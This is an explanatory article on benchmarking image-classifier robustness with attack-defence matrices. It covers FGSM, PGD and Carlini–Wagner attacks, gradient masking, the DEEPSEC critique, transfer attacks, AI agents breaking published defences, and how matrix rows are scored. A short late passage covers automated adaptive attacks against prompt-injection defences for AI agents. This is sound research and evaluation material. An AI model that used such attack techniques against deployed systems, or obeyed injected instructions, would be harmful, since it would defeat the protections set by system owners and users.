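# Benchmarking the robustness of image classifiers by testing every attack against every defence

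## What is an attack-defence matrix?

An attack-defence matrix is a table of test results for image classifiers. Each row is a defence, a classifier trained, modified or wrapped to resist attacks. Each column is an attack, a procedure for making classifiers err. Each cell gives the result of testing one defence against one attack, usually as a percentage of test images. Researchers in adversarial machine learning build these tables to learn which defences work, and many robustness rankings come directly from them.

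An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are neural networks. The network receives the picture as a list of numbers, with three per pixel in a colour image (for red, green and blue). It computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Most tests use public collections of labelled pictures. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images 32 pixels on a side, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. MNIST, the easiest of the common collections, consists of handwritten digits. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it labels correctly.

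A classifier can have high clean accuracy and still fail on pictures that look unchanged to a person. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the values in a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, and a strong ImageNet network gave it a different label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to cause such a mistake.

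### Threat models and budgets

A test of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker may change. Without limits on those changes, anyone could make a classifier fail by painting the picture black. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that, without a threat model, claims about a defence are often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

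Attacks are usually divided by aim into untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, and targeted attacks, which are harder because they need one particular wrong label. The attacker's knowledge varies more. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the defended network itself, including all its parameters, and can compute on it freely. Other attackers see only the scores it returns, or only the final label. A transfer attack can need even less access, because the attacker computes the altered images on a different model and then submits them to the defended one. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* describes an early example from 2016, in which the attackers sent 800 queries to digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and by Google, trained a stand-in model on the answers, and altered 10,000 test images using only the stand-in. The Amazon classifier mislabelled 96.19%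 of the altered images and the Google classifier 88.94%.

Results obtained under different threat models should not be compared on one scale. A backdoor attack, for example, tampers with training so that a trigger in the image later produces the attacker's label. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that the success rate of backdoor attacks and the damage from an adversarial patch measure different risks.

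Researchers mostly limit what the attacker may change by setting a norm and a budget. A norm measures the size of the change to an image. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels changed, ℓ1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, ℓ2 takes their Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ takes only the size of the largest single change. The budget, written ε, is the largest size allowed in the chosen norm.

The most common setting on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8. The limit is written as a fraction because most classifiers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. A value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anything from 0 to 11, since the result must still be a valid image. The attacker may change all 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once, each in whichever direction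 does the most harm.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets each allow changes that the other forbids. If every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image moves by the full 8/255 that the ℓ∞ budget allows, the ℓ2 length of the change is (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, sets the ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 at 0.5, so an ℓ2 attacker could not make that change. But the ℓ2 attacker could use the whole 0.5 on a single colour value and move it by 127 levels, when the ℓ∞ budget allows only 8.

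A budget as small as 8/255 is meant to ensure that the change leaves the image's true label alone. Larger budgets can fail to do this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, mention an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 and point out that an attacker allowed more than 0.5 per pixel can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. No classifier can identify the original picture from that square, so the 70% can only have come from a poor attack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that even 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because simple detectors pick out nearly all the images that RobustBench's standard attacks alter at that budget. The RobustBench leaderboard uses 4/255 for ImageNet.

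Some networks rescale pixels to run from −1 to 1, or from −3 to 3, so the same ε means a different change to the picture. Most papers measure the change after this rescaling, which *ROBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) calls a mistake.

### The attacks and defences that recur

A handful of methods turn up in almost every matrix. The oldest of these attacks is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It relies on the loss, a number that is large when the network's scores are far from the true label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network. FGSM leaves the network alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture:

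$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its true label and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only that direction and moves the value by the full ε. With ε = 8/255, a typical value goes up or down by 8 levels in a single step. This method takes little compute, but it is crude. Carlini and colleagues warn that FGSM was not designed as a strong test and should never be the only attack in an evaluation.

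Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the budget and takes many small FGSM-like steps instead of one large one. After each step, it moves the image back within the budget if necessary and recomputes the gradient. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels within a budget of 8, with 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest test.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that works. It minimises

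$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

where δ is the change to the image and f is a function that drops to zero or below exactly when the network gives the label the attacker wants. The constant c sets how much weight success gets against smallness, and the attack searches for the smallest c that still succeeds. An attack of this kind has no budget built in, so a benchmark has to impose one afterwards. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, do it by putting the original image back whenever the change exceeds ε.

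On the other side, adversarial training is the defence that has held up best. The trainer attacks the network during training and teaches it the right labels for the attacked images. With FGSM as the training attack, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. That sounds better than it is, because Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way at large budgets had no resistance to PGD. They trained against PGD instead, which amounts to solving

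$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

For the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ with the highest loss L. The trainer chooses network parameters θ that keep even this loss low, which is the outer minimum. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the quality of the defence depends on how good that approximation is.

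Input preprocessing tries to remove the attacker's change from an image before passing it to the unmodified network. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tests five such transformations, including JPEG compression, random cropping and rounding every colour value to 3 bits. How well this works depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) note that these defences fail against white-box attackers who know about them. However, a learned denoiser won the defence track of the competition they describe, where attackers did not have access to the defences.

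Rounding is also the easiest way to understand gradient masking, a defence (often an accidental one) that hides useful gradients without moving the decision boundary, the border between images given one label and images given another. Suppose a classifier rounds every colour value before reading the picture. A very small change to the input then usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original picture. Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy, and the classifier appears fully robust. But the misclassified pictures nearby still exist, and an attacker who computes them on another model can often use them to fool this one. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes such defences as exploiting weaknesses in some attacks without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense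 of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking.

### What goes into a cell

To fill one cell, the tester takes N labelled test images, runs the attack on each, gives the altered images to the defence and counts. The usual entry is robust accuracy, the share of the N images that the defence still labels correctly:

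$$\text{Acc}(C, A) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big( C(A(x_i)) = y_i \big)$$

C is the defended classifier, A the attack, and the symbol **1** equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy more strictly, as the share of images that a classifier gets right under every permitted change. This share can't in general be computed, so they too run attacks and report how many images the classifier still gets right. If an attack misses a change that would fool the classifier, the image is counted as correct. For classifiers that don't answer at random, the figure in a cell can therefore be higher than the strict robust accuracy, but not lower.

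The other common entry is the attack success rate, which papers calculate with different denominators. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues count only the images that the defence classified correctly before the attack, and calculate the share of those that it misclassifies under attack. For targeted attacks, they divide by all N images. Kurakin and colleagues divide by all images in both cases. If a defence classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and an untargeted attack reduces that to 600 while the other 100 stay misclassified, robust accuracy is 60%. The attack success rate is 300/900, or 33.3%, by Dong and colleagues' method and 400/1,000, or 40%, by Kurakin and colleagues' method, which also counts the 100 images that the defence misclassified before the attack.

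A column heading such as "PGD" or "CW" names a family of attacks, and the accuracy in each cell depends on settings that papers rarely give, as Maho and colleagues complain. For example, one row comes from a network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD on CIFAR-10, which had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, with full access to the network, FGSM reduced accuracy to 56.1%, PGD with 7 steps to 50.0%, PGD with 20 steps to 45.8%, and an attack labelled "CW" to 46.8%. The 13 extra PGD steps lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. The "CW" attack used Carlini and Wagner's loss function but searched with PGD, so it was not quite the attack in their paper.

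### Why researchers cross many attacks with many defences

If a matrix had only one cell, a high robust accuracy in it could mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak.

Defensive distillation is the standard example of a defence that looked strong because the attacks tested against it were weak. It trains a second network on the softened scores of a first one, and it cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built new attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried. An attack can also look stronger than it is. Kurakin and colleagues observe that when a new attack does well, it can be hard to tell whether the attack is strong or its inventor implemented the defence badly.

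Testing more combinations can help show whether an attack failed because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. If an attack breaks nine defences and fails on the tenth, that is some evidence that the tenth is strong. If it fails on all ten, the more likely explanation is that the attack is weak, and adding a row for an ordinary undefended classifier makes this check more informative. Dong and colleagues test 16 defences with 15 attacks. The defences are split evenly between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the results form two matrices, each with an undefended classifier as one of its eight rows.

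The 2017 contest was much larger. Teams submitted 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, which would have made 16,692 pairs if every program had run properly. The organisers split 5,000 secret images into batches of 100 and randomly gave each batch a budget of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255. They ran every attack on every batch, trimmed any change that exceeded the budget, and then had every defence label every altered image. Independent teams wrote the attacks, so defenders could not choose ones that were easy to beat.

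A matrix with many attacks can still be a weak test of a defence. PGD differs from the older basic iterative method only in its random starting point, so surviving both is little more evidence of robustness than surviving one. A defence that masks its gradients can also score well against many gradient-based attacks even if it is not robust.

### Reading a small matrix

The following matrix is invented. It gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of three defences against four attacks on the same 1,000 images.

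| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 10 |
| D2 | 62 | 60 | 58 | 50 |
| D3 | 72 | 30 | 64 | 60 |

The entry for D3 under A2 is 30, meaning that D3 correctly labelled 300 of the 1,000 images after A2 altered them. The table does not show which 300 these were, and they are not necessarily among the 640 that D3 labels correctly under A3.

A row holds the defence fixed and varies the attack. D1 keeps 860 images or more against A1, A2 and A3, but only 100 against A4. Testing D1 with only the first three attacks would not have revealed this drop. D2's row varies less, from 62 down to 50. D3 is lowest against A2 and stays at 60 against A4, the attack that most weakens D1. Reducing a row to one score requires a separate decision about how to combine the results.

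Each column shows one attack against every defence. D1, D2 and D3 keep 100, 500 and 600 images under A4, and 880, 600 and 300 under A2. A2 therefore does far more damage than A4 to D3 but far less to D1, so which attack is stronger depends on the defence. Carlini and colleagues likewise point out that no real attack is strongest against every model.

This table lacks a column for clean accuracy, which a real one should have. Without it, D2's 62 under A1 could mean that the attack made a very accurate classifier misclassify a third of the images it had been getting right, or that the attack had no effect on a classifier with a clean accuracy of 62%. Both are plausible, since the CIFAR-10 defences that Dong and colleagues tested ranged in clean accuracy from 66.3% to 94.1%.

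## Was each attack made for the defence it is scored against?

In the invented matrix above, D1 scores 86 against A3. To interpret that score, a reader needs to know which network A3 targeted when it altered the 1,000 images. Most attacks search for a harmful change, and a search guided by one network often finds changes that have no effect on another.

Benchmarks fill cells in three ways. In a replay, the tester runs the attack on an undefended network, saves the altered images and tests every defence on them. In a direct run, the tester aims the standard attack at each defended network, so each defence gets its own images. An adaptive attack takes more work, because somebody has to study how one defence works and design an attack to get round it.

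With 16 attacks and 13 defences, replay takes 16 attack runs per dataset, while running the attacks directly against each defence takes up to 208. Adaptive attacks take at least 13 separate research projects.

The classifier that rounds its input, described earlier, would get a different score under each of three tests. FGSM run directly on it has no effect. Adversarial images made on an undefended network and replayed on this classifier would probably fool it some of the time, since rounding removes only part of the change. An attacker who knew about the rounding could allow for it and would probably do much better. So the direct run is the weakest of the three tests, even though it has full access to the defence.

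### DEEPSEC and its critic

The best-known dispute about replay concerns *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019), a platform that put 16 attacks and 13 defences into one code base and tested them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the project's public instructions, the user first trains an ordinary network and picks clean images at random. Each attack alters those images using the ordinary network, and the program saves the results. After the attacks have finished, the user builds the defended networks and tests them on the saved images.

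Ling and colleagues presented the results as a test of "non-adaptive and white-box" robustness, and concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective. On CIFAR-10, the defence with the highest average was naive adversarial training (NAT), which trains on images from a simple attack. It scored higher than PGD training, the method of Mądry and colleagues.

Nicholas Carlini, co-inventor of the Carlini–Wagner attack, disputed almost all of this. His first objection in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (2019) was to replaying attack images. A white-box test needs direct access to each defence, even when the attack is an unmodified standard one. DEEPSEC's images came from an attacker who had never seen or queried the defended network, so the platform was measuring transfer. Carlini compares this to judging one cipher by the pattern that breaks a different cipher. The choice of test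 greatly affects the verdict. DEEPSEC found every defence at least somewhat effective, but Carlini writes that most of them have 0% robustness to the best attacks then known.

The attacks were also too weak against undefended networks. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, DEEPSEC's version of FGSM fooled the undefended network on 30.4% of the digits. Carlini reimplemented the attack and reached 66% on the same network. The gap is too large to be chance, since 16 reruns of DEEPSEC's own code averaged 32.7%. JSMA, which changes a small number of pixels, succeeded on 76% of images in DEEPSEC and 95% with the official public code. DEEPSEC's PGD reached 82.4%, whereas earlier work had reported 100%.

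FGSM lost half its strength when it was rewritten, even though it is only one line of mathematics. Any team that rewrites every attack for its own platform risks weakening them in the same way. A weakened attack makes the scores in its column too high, but the column looks normal because every defence's score is inflated.

PGD training had the opposite problem, an error that lowers the scores in a defence's row. The method trains only on attacked images, but DEEPSEC mixed in clean ones. DEEPSEC also used a smaller network than the method requires and stopped after 20 passes through the training data instead of 83. Carlini suggests that these differences may explain why NAT scored higher. Replay may have contributed too, because a network that fails when PGD runs directly on it can still do well on images made by attacking a different network. DEEPSEC's design can't show how much each cause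 contributed.

Carlini examined the code for four attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each. That leaves 12 attacks and 12 defences unexamined, so nobody knows how many other cells are wrong.

The hardest error to spot is comparing success rates that have different denominators. LLC is a single-step attack that pushes an image towards the network's least likely label. ILLC repeats that step many times and is much stronger. Yet against PGD training, DEEPSEC gave LLC a success rate of 39% and ILLC only 16.3%, because it replayed only the images that had already fooled the undefended network. That was 134 of 1,000 images for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC, so LLC fooled the defence with about 52 images and ILLC with 163.

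The 866 LLC images that DEEPSEC left out had failed to fool an undefended network, so presumably few of them would have fooled a defended one. If none did, LLC's success rate over the full 1,000 images would be about 5%, and the order of the two attacks would reverse. This error invalidates comparisons between columns, but defences within one column can still be compared because they all face the same images.

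Carlini presented the critique as a poster at the conference where DEEPSEC appeared. Ling and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. The project's README includes a call for updated versions of existing algorithms but no discussion of the critique. According to ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC* record, the code last changed on 21 May 2019, the same month as the critique.

### When replay is a fair test

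Replay is still reasonable because many real attackers cannot access the network they want to fool. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that companies usually keep a network's parameters secret and can limit the number of queries, whereas an attacker who transfers images needs only a single attempt and similar training data, which is often public. They regard transfer as the most realistic and threatening kind of attack. Replay also gives a well-controlled comparison, since every defence in a column is tested on identical images. It is the natural design when attackers have no access to the defences, as in the 2017 contest.

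Carlini accepts part of this, telling readers to disregard DEEPSEC's main tables except as a study of how well attacks transfer. Read that way, the replay was legitimate and the label "white-box" was the mistake, though the faulty implementations and the denominators would still need fixing.

Shouling Ji and Ting Wang, who co-wrote DEEPSEC, later worked on *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which tested replay against the commercial image-recognition services of Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. The study varied the source network, its training data and the attack in 180 combinations, and tested 36,000 altered images made from 200 originals per task. The attacks did poorly on average, but the study found that careful design could give stable success rates.

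Their results also suggest that replay can rank attacks in a different order from direct testing, which would be a worse flaw in a quick approximation than making every score a bit too high. Single-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones, but in the direct tests by Mądry and colleagues described earlier, the iterative attack PGD did more damage than single-step FGSM. The settings are far apart, so this is not a clean comparison.

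Transfer attacks also differ in which network the images come from. Mao and colleagues found that no source architecture was best against all the services. Fenaux and colleagues looked at whether the source network is itself defended. Earlier benchmarks of transfer attacks had used only undefended sources.

Fenaux and colleagues collected 98 undefended and 92 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, taking the defended ones from RobustBench. Nine networks did not run with every attack, which left 181. Of these, 18 served as sources for the attack images and the other 163 as targets, so no network faced images made on itself. The nine attacks included AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard test, which runs a fixed set of four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them breaks it. The attacks used RobustBench's ℓ∞ budgets. To choose the defended sources, they ranked the defended networks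 on each dataset by their accuracy when AutoAttack ran directly on them, and took the worst, the median and the best.

The table shows how much the attacks raised the targets' error rates, in percentage points of all test images, averaged over the nine attacks.

| Dataset and target | Undefended sources | Median defended source |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 9.0 |
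| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Attacks work best when the network they were made on matches the target. Attacks made on a defended network do more than three times as much damage to defended CIFAR-10 networks as attacks made on an undefended one. That damage is still small compared with what the same attacks do to undefended networks.

The averages include some attacks that barely work. The two weakest, BIA and SSAH, worked slightly better against defended ImageNet networks when the source was undefended. The effect is clearer among the stronger attacks. The best of the nine added 4.6 points of error to the defended CIFAR-10 networks from an undefended source, while an attack called VNI-FGSM added 17.2 points, 3.73 times as much, from the median defended source.

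Replaying AutoAttack images can give very different results from running the attack directly on each defence. The 66 defended CIFAR-10 targets mislabelled 12.3% of clean images on average. AutoAttack images made on undefended networks raised this only to 13.9%, and images from the median defended source raised it to 25.1%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, a 2024 critique discussed below, gives a 29% success rate for the best attacks against the strongest defence then known, at the same budget. The average defence therefore appears about twice as robust to images from an undefended source as the strongest defence does to attacks made for it.

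Fenaux and colleagues also model the choice of source as a game. The defender decides whether to deploy a defended network, and the attacker chooses an attack and a kind of source. The attacker's best strategy always uses a defended source on CIFAR-10, and does so about 96% of the time on ImageNet. A matrix that replays only images from undefended networks, as DEEPSEC's does, therefore represents an attacker with a poor strategy, even if transfer attacks are the only threat considered.

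The defended source's robustness seems to matter less. Fenaux and colleagues used each of ten defended CIFAR-10 networks, from the weakest to the strongest, as a source against the others. For every attack, the correlation between the source's robustness and the success of the attack images made on it lay between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that robustness is not a significant factor, but with only ten sources they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

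### Attacks designed for one defence

Running every attack directly on every defence removes the problem of choosing a source, but it does not guarantee a good test. Sabre, a defence published in 2024, filters and reconstructs each image before classifying it. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of the best CIFAR-10 attacks at ε = 8/255 from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traces this result to gradient masking caused by a bug in the developers' evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. The developers then added a component to the defence, but the revised version contained another bug. Changing one more line reduced its robust accuracy to below the baseline.

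Sabre is an extreme case because its masking was accidental and could be removed with one line of code. Often the attacker has to understand the defence and build an attack for it. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues did this for thirteen published defences and showed that all thirteen were weaker than claimed, even though their designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. Existing techniques were enough to build a better attack on each defence, and the team thought the problem with most evaluations was that people used these techniques poorly. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each needs tuning to its defence.

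Adaptive attacks fit awkwardly into a matrix. Each is designed for a particular defence, but a column is useful because it holds the attack fixed while the defence varies. Suppose D1 rounds its input and D2 tries to detect altered images. An adaptive attack on D1 deals with the rounding, and one on D2 deals with the detector. If both results go into a column headed "adaptive", the reader is comparing two attacks as well as two defences. Running D1's attack on D2 would keep the column consistent, but the attack would not be adapted to D2.

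The alternative to a grid is to list, for each defence, the lowest accuracy recorded under any attack so far. But this list partly measures how hard people have tried to break each defence, so one that nobody attacks keeps its original score. RobustBench combines the two approaches. It runs AutoAttack on every network, which keeps the main column consistent, and also welcomes adaptive evaluations from outside, especially where AutoAttack flags that its figure may be too high.

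### Can the adaptive attacker be a program?

A column could also keep a constant meaning if it represented one attacker rather than one attack. The attacker would study each defence with the same resources and write whatever attack seemed best against it. Human experts are too scarce for this, but a language model that can read and run code might be suitable.

*AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues (2025), is a benchmark built on this plan. Its website, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, has a results table with one row per defence, a column for no attack, and a column for each attacking model or combination of models. The table is an attack-defence matrix in which every cell can contain a different attack.

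The team started from 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that certainly described a defence, came with code and differed enough from one another. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. The code from 46 papers worked, giving 51 implementations. The team added 24 defences from a self-study course, which are real methods rewritten for the course to be easy to analyse.

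For each defence, the attacking model receives the code, a working way to run the defended network, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget (8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.3 for MNIST). It can also receive the paper, though this did not help in early trials. It must return altered versions of the 1,000 images and can use any method to make them. The benchmark counts a defence as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. This is lenient to the defence, since one that drops from 90% to 50% still counts as unbroken. The team would prefer people to report the full set of accuracies.

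In the first results, from March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only 6 of the 51 real implementations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 exercises and 11 real implementations. Against its attacks, the real implementations had an average robust accuracy of 63.5%, compared with 85.8% when the images were left unchanged.

The team split the work into four stages, which shows where the agents got stuck. The agent first had to run the defence as a simple function from image to scores, then obtain usable gradients from it, then make FGSM work, and finally extend the attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage on 31 of the 51 defences, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the fourth on 11.

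So 20 of the agent's 40 failures came at the first stage, before it had tested the defence's robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that this version does not have. When a defence had misleading gradients, the agent never overcame them, and these are the defences that most need an adaptive attack. The agent succeeded mainly by getting a standard attack to run properly on somebody else's code. This would have helped DEEPSEC, but it is closer to a direct run than to what Tramèr and colleagues did by hand.

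Results improved within months. In the July 2025 conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that all their agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. There does not seem to be a published rerun with 2026 models, and the website's table stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models have become much more capable since then, so an agent could probably break well over 37% of the real defences now.

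In the March version, the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, and a full pass over all 75 took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one GPU. At the higher price, an automated attempt on each of DEEPSEC's 13 defences would cost less than $50. *Auto-ART* (2026) proposes a follow-up benchmark using defence code from popular public repositories and estimates that a full run would cost $50 to $200. A stronger agent working for longer would cost more, but probably still far less than an expert's time. Getting old code to run may cost more than running the agent.

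Affordable attacks are useful only if they are also strong, and the evidence on whether they are is mixed. Some of it comes from a neighbouring field, language model security. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods, and argues that every new defence should at least be tested against this kind of automated search.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. With an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a fixed attack almost never succeeded against five of the defences, but the automated adaptive attack succeeded more often against four of those five. When *APEX* (2026) tried the same automated attack with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack did little better than the original ones, and the researchers left it out of their adaptive tests.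 A matrix that listed this result as "adaptive" would have given the defence credit for surviving a weak attack.

In an automated matrix, a low accuracy under an agent's attack is solid evidence that the defence is weak, because anyone can check that the altered images stay within the budget and count how many the defence gets wrong. A high accuracy shows only that this agent failed, perhaps because of a library version. Including defences that experts have already broken would help to expose a weak agent, just as an undefended row helps to expose a weak standard attack. If the agent cannot break those defences, its failures against others are little evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty candidates, all published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

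The published attack may have been in the agent's training data, which would make these rows too easy. This hardly mattered in early 2025, because the agents did not do significantly better even when given the attack paper. A stronger model could probably use the paper, so the check would work best with defences whose breaks were published after the model's training data was collected.

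## Should a defence be scored by its average or its worst result?

To rank the defences, the tester has to reduce each defence's row of the matrix to a single score. Benchmarks use three such scores, and they do not all put the same defence first on the invented matrix.

Take one row with M attacks and N images. Let s be 1 if the defence labels image i correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. The row mean averages the cells:

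$$\text{row mean} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{a=1}^{M} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{a,i}$$

The worst-cell score takes the lowest cell:

$$\text{worst cell} = \min_{a} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{a,i}$$

The per-image worst case counts an image only if the defence labels it correctly after every attack:

$$\text{per-image worst case} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a} \; s_{a,i}$$

For the worst-cell score, the attacker picks one attack and uses it on every image, while for the per-image worst case, the attacker may use a different attack on each.

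| | Row mean | Worst cell | Per-image worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 68.5 | 10 | 0 to 10 |
| D2 | 57.5 | 50 | 0 to 50 |
| D3 | 56.5 | 30 | 0 to 30 |

The defences rank D1, D2, D3 by mean and D2, D3, D1 by worst cell, so a single bad cell is enough to move D1 from first to last.

The final column contains ranges because the matrix does not record which images each attack broke. D2 fails on 380 images under A1, 400 under A2, 420 under A3 and 500 under A4. If the 500 include all the others, then 500 images survive everything and the score is 50. But A1 and A2 might break entirely different images, 780 in total, and A3 could break the remaining 220. D2 would then score 0, even though none of its cells is below 50. In general,

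$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{a} (1 - \text{Acc}_a)\Big) \;\le\; \text{per-image worst case} \;\le\; \min_a \text{Acc}_a$$

The lower limit is useful only when the cells are high. For example, a defence with cells of 98, 97, 96 and 95 has a score between 86 and 95. In the invented matrix, all three lower limits are 0, so any of the three defences could be the best.

Knowing the clean accuracy can narrow the range greatly. Suppose D2 labels 62% of clean images correctly and no attack corrects a mistake. The same 380 images are then wrong in every column, and the attacks break at most 0, 20, 40 and 120 more. At least 440 images survive every attack, so D2 scores between 44 and 50.

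A benchmark can avoid this guesswork by publishing the result for each image. For 16 attacks, 13 defences and 1,000 images, that means 208,000 yes-or-no answers, or about 26 kilobytes.

*New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes an addition to a widely used library of attacks, gives the extreme case. If each of n attacks fools a classifier on a different 1/n of the images, the error rate in the worst cell is only 1/n, but an attacker who can choose the attack for each image always succeeds. The addition, called attack bundling, keeps the most damaging result for each image.

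Real gaps are usually much smaller. Carlini and colleagues recommend per-image reporting as strictly more useful, but add that accuracy under the single worst attack is often very close to the per-image figure. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, lists the accuracy of 46 classifiers under each of its four attacks, along with the per-image worst case. The per-image figure is more than one percentage point below the lowest of the four for only five classifiers, and the largest gap is 2.2 points. For all five, the defence's own designers had published an accuracy at least 23 points too high.

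When two defences are close, small differences between measures can change which one ranks higher. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares ordinary adversarial training with the same training plus an added component, FTA2C, using FGSM, two lengths of PGD and a Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. FTA2C does better against all four attacks, and its lowest accuracy against any one of them is 1.24 points higher. If an image counts as correct only when it is classified correctly under all four attacks, the lead shrinks to 0.46 points. Under AutoAttack, FTA2C is 0.08 points behind, or eight images in 10,000.

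### The 2017 competition

The 2017 NIPS contest shows how far a real defence's average result can be from its worst. It had 156 attacks, 107 defences and 5,000 secret images. The organisers collected images that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. Teams could practise on another 1,000 images in three development rounds, but only the final round counted. Each program had 500 seconds per batch of 100 images.

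A defence earned one point for each altered image it labelled correctly. Its score was its share of the possible points, which is the row mean:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big( d(a(I_k)) = y_k \big)$$

Here A is the set of attacks, I an image and y its true label. An untargeted attack earned a point for each wrong label, averaged over the set D of defences:

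$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|\,N} \sum_{d \in D} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big( d(a(I_k)) \neq y_k \big)$$

A targeted attack earned a point only if the defence returned the target label. Programs that crashed or ran out of time on any input did not count towards their opponents' scores. Dividing the winners' points by their final scores shows that 145 attacks counted towards the defence scores and 105 defences towards the attack scores.

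After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defence's worst score against any single attack, which had not counted towards the ranking. The table gives both scores in per cent.

| Rank | Defence | Mean | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5 | 26.7 |
| 4 | erko | 91.2 | 29.2 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1 | 6.8 |
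| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3 | 1.9 |

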